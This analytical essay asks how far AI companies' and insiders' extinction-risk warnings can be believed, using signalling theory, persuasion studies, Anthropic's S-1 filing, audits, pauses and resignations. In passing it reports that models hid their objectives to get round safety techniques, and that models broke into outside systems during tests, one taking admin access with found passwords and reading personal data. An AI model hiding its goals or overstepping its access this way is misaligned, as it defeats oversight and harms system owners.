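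For example, imagine the true risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Only the speaker knows it, and the speaker wants listeners to believe a figure ten points too high. If listeners believed exact figures, the speaker would add ten points. Once they learned to subtract ten, the speaker would add twenty, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. The speaker can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 30%. Listeners will then assume the middle of the range, 65% or 15%. A speaker who knows the risk is exactly 30% wants them to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so the speaker gains nothing by choosing the wrong range.

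If the speaker wants to add only two percentage points to the estimate, they can credibly distinguish up to five ranges of risk. If they want to add 25 points or more, listeners can't learn anything from what they say. So when an executive with a moderate interest in sounding alarming says "10%", listeners should treat it as something vaguer, such as "not negligible".

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when people who know little should believe someone who knows more. According to Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, the listener has to think the speaker knows something useful and probably wants the same outcome. In their basic model, an informed speaker who shares the listener's interests tells the truth and one with opposite interests lies. Someone who puts the danger at 10% and is 60% sure that an informed speaker shares their interests should therefore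 raise their estimate only to 14% after a warning, but to 50% if they are 90% sure.

A listener who doubts a speaker's motives may still have reason to believe a claim if someone can check it, if the speaker faces a penalty for lying, or if the speaker loses something by making it. Jurors rely on the first two conditions when they believe witnesses they have never met, because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and prosecutors can charge them with perjury.

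Lupia and McCubbins tested this by paying people $1 each time they correctly predicted a coin toss. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and a hidden die roll determined whether the adviser earned money when the participant was right or when the participant was wrong. In some trials, the experimenters added a penalty for lying or a chance that they would replace a false statement with the truth. With either of these in place, participants could sensibly follow an adviser without knowing the adviser's interests or trusting their character.

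They also ran a telephone experiment with 1,464 people, in which a well-known conservative or liberal talk show host supported or opposed spending on prisons. The host's influence depended on how much people thought he knew and how often they thought they agreed with him. Such impressions can easily persuade people, but people also need them to be correct to choose well. Someone who wrongly thinks that an AI company shares their interests will be persuaded and misled.

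### What experiments found about speakers with an interest

People give extra weight to warnings that go against the speaker's own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had students read an argument about the powers of courts and prosecutors, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker prosecutors, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

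Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, distinguished two reasons to distrust a speaker. The speaker's background may have given them a one-sided view of the facts, or they may be telling an audience what it wants to hear. Participants read a politician's speech supporting environmental protection. It persuaded them more when his background or his audience was pro-business, because they saw him as less biased and concluded that the facts had led him to say it.

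The second reason suggests a test for AI executives. A warning to investors should persuade people more than the same warning to safety researchers. But in both experiments, it was obvious which position served the speaker's interest. Listeners disagree about whether a warning helps or hurts an AI company, so one person may take it as an admission and another as advertising.

Listeners may also discount good evidence because of who paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The trials varied in quality, and each summary named a drug company, a government institute or no funder. For excellent and poor trials alike, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the named funder was a company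 as when it was the government.

Some discount is reasonable, since a company can leave trials that go badly unpublished. But the doctors could see how well each trial was designed, and a rigorous trial leaves less room for bias. If listeners treat AI companies the same way, they will discount a careful safety test almost as heavily as an executive's guess.

Disclosing an interest doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people who had seen jars of coins only briefly and from a distance estimated the coins' value, with suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive wasn't disclosed, and about $24 when they knew it would be.

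The people making the estimates discounted the advice more when they knew about the payment, but not enough. Their average estimates were $14, $17 and $18, respectively. Disclosure made their estimates less accurate, probably because advisers felt freer to exaggerate, or thought they had to exaggerate more to make up for the discount.

Correcting for a commercial stake in AI is even harder. The people looking at coins at least knew that the advice was too high. Someone who reads "The author owns shares in an AI company" before an estimate of 10% may not know whether to adjust it up or down. Disclosure is still better than secrecy, because it lets journalists and other experts look for signs of bias.

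Admitting to a selfish motive can increase trust when people already suspect one. In *How Organizational Motives and Communications Affect Public Trust in Organizations*, Terwel and colleagues (2009) studied Dutch reactions to storing carbon dioxide underground. People expected oil companies to support it for profit and environmental groups to support it for the public good. They trusted an oil company more when it gave economic reasons than environmental ones. An AI company that says "We expect to make a lot of money from this, and we also think it could kill people" might therefore sound more honest than one that mentions only its duty to humanity. But while being open about profits makes a company seem more honest in general, it doesn't make the company's estimate of an unprecedented danger accurate.

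### Warning investors under legal liability

For years, talking about extinction did Anthropic little harm and may even have helped its brand. State of AI pointed out that this would change when the company sold shares to the public, because American law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong. Investors can sue if the disclosure document contains an important false statement or leaves out an important fact.

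Anthropic filed the document for its share sale on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. Anthropic also said that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are misaligned may decline as a result. No single insurer could cover the worst accidents, and perhaps the whole insurance industry could not. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in the document for Meta's share sale.

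These warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than they look. The law punishes a company much more readily for leaving out a danger than for listing one that never happens. A company with competent lawyers would probably have listed extinction even if it privately thought the idea was nonsense. Anthropic had an added reason to list it, because Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment research, had publicly put the chance above 10%. If the company had left extinction out, any investor who later lost money could have quoted him in court. The wording "could pose" also doesn't commit the company to any probability.

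Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger of AI by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and trying to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Someone who had read only Hubinger's post would expect a more alarming document. The filing's mild tone counts somewhat against the theory that Anthropic uses fear to sell shares, because a share sale was its best chance to do so.

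Liability gives listeners more reason to believe specific statements of fact. Mills reports that, according to Anthropic, four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. A listener has good reason to believe this even if Anthropic's managers are entirely cynical, because inventing it would be illegal and embarrassing.

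Legal liability also makes a company's reassurances more credible. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight in those incidents. If its own records showed otherwise, it could face very expensive lawsuits. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the company was to find such evidence if it existed.

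Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether its warnings help or hurt it with investors. The company sold shares at $83 each on November 18, in an offering worth about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The planned range was $70 to $78, so the warnings evidently didn't frighten buyers away. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the resulting value of the company at $1.5 trillion, far more than the $965 billion at which investors had valued it in May but less than the $2 trillion that bankers had discussed before the sale. The rise since May could be cited as evidence that fear attracts investors, and the shortfall from $2 trillion as evidence that it repels them, but Anthropic's revenue also changed a great deal over those months, and its growth had slowed by the autumn.

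Anthropic's voluntary statements to investors are more informative than the disclosures the law required. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that in a promotional video for the share sale, chief executive Dario Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles" if the company does this right, and that Anthropic must manage the risks carefully. This sounds more like a company promoting AI's benefits than its dangers, although it is only one video.

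OpenAI also sent regulators a filing in June 2026, but confidentially, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). No public version appears to have followed, so outsiders can't yet compare what the two companies tell investors about the same danger.

### Outside auditors

In a September 2026 agreement with the Trump administration, AI companies accepted outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

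A larger penalty for false claims can make up for weaker checks, and better checks can make up for a smaller penalty. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by falsely claiming that a model passed its safety tests, but would lose that gain and pay a penalty if an auditor found out. If the penalty is $100 million, lying is profitable unless the chance of discovery is above about 91%. If the penalty is $10 billion, a chance of about 9% is enough to deter it. The agreement is voluntary, so the penalty for a false claim may be little more than embarrassment, and auditors would then need to be very likely to discover it.

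An insincere company would probably sign such an agreement too, particularly if the alternative was a law, so signing is weak evidence of sincerity. The terms of the company's contract with its auditor are better evidence, since an insincere company would want to choose a friendly firm, limit what that firm can see and keep the right to approve its report.

Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect can be very unreliable. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and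 had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

Once claims can be checked, listeners can also learn from what a company doesn't publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Under those conditions, companies with excellent test results would publish them. Listeners would then suspect the rest of having worse results, so companies with fairly good results would publish too, until only those with the worst results kept quiet. This works only if listeners know the results exist, so a public list of the tests auditors ran on each model would be useful even if some results stayed secret.

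An auditor can't verify a p(doom) of 10%, but could confirm, for example, that a model had hidden its objectives in 12 of 1,000 tests. People could still disagree about what that result implies for more capable systems, but they wouldn't have to take the company's word for the result itself.

### Pauses and refusals

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. Stopping is expensive because rivals keep working and costly computers may stand idle.

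But an act is a costly signal only if it costs an insincere company much more than a sincere one. OpenAI would have had good reasons to pause even if it cared nothing about extinction, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and another escape would have brought lawsuits and angry politicians. Suppose a company that feared losing control would pause after such an incident 90% of the time, and a company that feared only bad publicity would do so 60% of the time. Someone who had thought OpenAI 50% likely to be sincere should then raise that probability only to 60%.

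A longer pause, before anything had gone wrong and while rivals were gaining ground, would be much harder to explain as damage control. A pause that outsiders could verify, for example by checking the electricity use of the company's data centres, would also be much harder to explain that way.

A company gives up less by promising to slow down than by pausing. Claims Journal reports that Amodei promised to slow the development of the most advanced models after the summer's security breaches. As Mowshowitz reads the share-sale document, Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That condition is reasonable for a sincere company, but an insincere one could also set it, expecting that the industry will never agree.

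Anthropic's dispute with the US military was more costly. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal court upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of lost sales and "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

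A company that cared only about money would probably have given way, if not in February, then once it knew the cost of refusing. Anthropic's refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that it will accept losses for some of its principles. But those principles were about how people use AI, and a company could hold them sincerely and still exaggerate the chance that AI will escape human control. The refusal may also have pleased recruits and some customers, so its net cost is uncertain.

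Anthropic's legal structure gives some reason to believe its warnings, though it may not be a lasting guarantee. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company that must balance shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to humanity could lead some investors to pay less for the shares, which would make the duty a real sacrifice. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like an ordinary governance body than one set up for AI safety. The evidence would be much stronger if the trust ever stopped a profitable product and the founders let the decision stand.

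### Giving up money

Employees can show they mean a warning by giving up money to make it. The clearest example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The New York Times reported that his refusal put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take former employees' shares away, but he didn't know that when he refused.

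Coxon also seems to have given up a lot of money by resigning. He was 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and left the industry weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. AI companies usually give employees their shares in stages, so someone who leaves within a year probably loses most of them. However, he may have kept shares from OpenAI, and someone with his experience could easily find another well-paid job if he changed his mind.

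It is difficult to see why someone who didn't believe the warning would give up money to make it. A few people might do it for fame, or to cite the danger as a respectable reason for leaving a job they disliked. But they could usually do either without giving up as much. Coxon could have published the same post after the share sale and made more money.

Evidence that a speaker is sincere supports a warning only as far as the speaker's judgment is good. People have given up everything they owned because they believed the world would end on a particular date. Coxon's years of training models show that he knew what the companies were building, but not that he could forecast its effects on humanity. Once listeners are sure that a speaker is sincere, they have almost no more reason to believe the warning if the speaker gives up even more money.

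Resignations also produce a biased sample, because newspapers report on the one researcher who leaves in fear and ignore the hundreds who stay. Some of those who stay are presumably frightened too, but think they can do more good from inside or want the money. Hubinger, for example, warned the public while still employed at Anthropic, shortly before the share sale, and presumably risked both his job and the value of any shares he holds.

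### "If they believed it, they would stop"

The most common objection to AI companies' warnings is that the companies keep building AI. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Most people who thought their work had even a 1% chance of killing everyone would find another job, so critics say he can't really believe his own estimate.

The companies reply that if they stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. This can be a good argument. Suppose Amodei thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic closes and 18% if it continues, because its safety research reduces the risk more than its competition increases it. He could then be terrified of AI and still keep the company running, because by his estimate closing it would make the world more dangerous.

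This reply explains how the warning could be sincere, but an insincere company would say the same thing, so it isn't evidence that the warning is sincere. The reply also assumes that the company's presence lowers the risk, which its managers have a strong financial motive to believe. If Anthropic's products push OpenAI and Google to hurry, its presence might instead raise the risk, for example from 20% to 22%.

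Every company can also give the reply at the same time. Five companies could each be right that stopping alone would make little difference, even if the risk would fall to 5% were they all to stop. A company that continues only because of its rivals should therefore strongly want enforceable limits on everyone, including itself, and should slow down when it has a comfortable lead. An insincere company would find reasons to oppose each specific limit and would use a lead to win more customers.

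By this test, the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It has called for stricter safeguards and an industry-wide slowdown. But Mowshowitz reports that its core business plan is to have AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Many of its own staff fear automated AI research most. Mills quotes Anthropic's admission that AI capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Commercial pressure will probably increase now that Anthropic has public shareholders. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe even when it has made the right decision.

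People can also believe something without acting on it. A doctor who smokes may be sincere about lung cancer, and is still worth listening to. The companies' failure to stop building AI is some evidence against their sincerity, but it is weaker than it seems, because a frightened person could have many reasons to keep working.

### Stakes other than shares

*If Anyone Builds It* cites academics, politicians and others without corporate incentives. They are closer to the first row of the table, but most have some other stake, and we can ask of them too whether they would have given the warning if the danger were small.

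A charity whose donors fund it to reduce AI risk would very likely warn of danger even if the danger weren't serious. If the probability that it issues a warning is 0.95 when the danger is serious and 0.8 when it isn't, the warning should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of serious danger only from 10% to about 12%. This is a slightly smaller change than for the company that gains by warning. The charity's staff may be completely sincere, but people who stopped believing in the danger would tend to leave, and donors would stop funding an organisation that announced it was no longer needed. The charity would give listeners far more information by lowering its estimate, since it loses by doing so.

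The career choices of a charity's staff can be better evidence than anything the charity publishes. A skilled AI researcher usually earns much less at a charity than at a leading company, so taking the job suggests sincere belief in the danger. But listeners shouldn't count that evidence again each time the charity issues a report, or treat five charities with the same donors and circle of friends as five independent sources.

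Academics also have a stake, though a smaller one. A professor who has spent ten years warning about AI would be embarrassed to be wrong and may depend on grants for studying the danger. Others study the harms AI already does and could lose money and attention if extinction came to dominate the subject. Some professors also own shares in AI companies or advise them. These interests can bias academics in different directions, so a large and varied group of them is more credible than any one member, provided they reached their views separately.

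Former staff know things that academics don't, but they may still own shares in the company, hold a grudge against it, or have a new career that depends on the warning. A former employee who founds a rival company has a commercial stake in saying that the old one is reckless. Former employees are easier to believe when they say that every company is reckless, including any that might hire them.

### Christiano on OpenAI's board

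Paul Christiano is a useful test case because his roles changed while his message stayed much the same. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded a nonprofit research group and then advised the US government on testing AI models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it. He also joined the board's safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his government post but withdrew from government work on OpenAI and on evaluating models. The foundation didn't mention pay or shares in its announcement.

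When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Axios reported that he also expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment methods, in which case "most people could die". He was still giving such warnings in November.

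His warnings probably became slightly more credible when he joined OpenAI's board. He now has better access to information about what its systems can do, and his warnings embarrass an organisation he helps to govern. He had said similar things for years, so nobody can plausibly claim that OpenAI prompted him.

OpenAI's motive for choosing Christiano is less clear. A company that wanted to look responsible might appoint a famous critic, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, praised what Christiano would bring to their oversight. But an insincere company would give the critic no power, and Jordan News reports that the safety committee has the final say over the release of new models. Outsiders will learn most from how the committee uses that power. The appointment will look like a real concession if the committee delays a finished product at great expense, or if Christiano publicly objects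 to a release and keeps his seat.

His silence has become harder to interpret. Before September, if he had stopped warning about AI, listeners could reasonably have guessed he was less worried. As a board member, he may keep quiet because the news is good, because he has promised confidentiality, or because he thinks he can achieve more in private. If he announced what would make him resign, people could learn something from his staying on the board.
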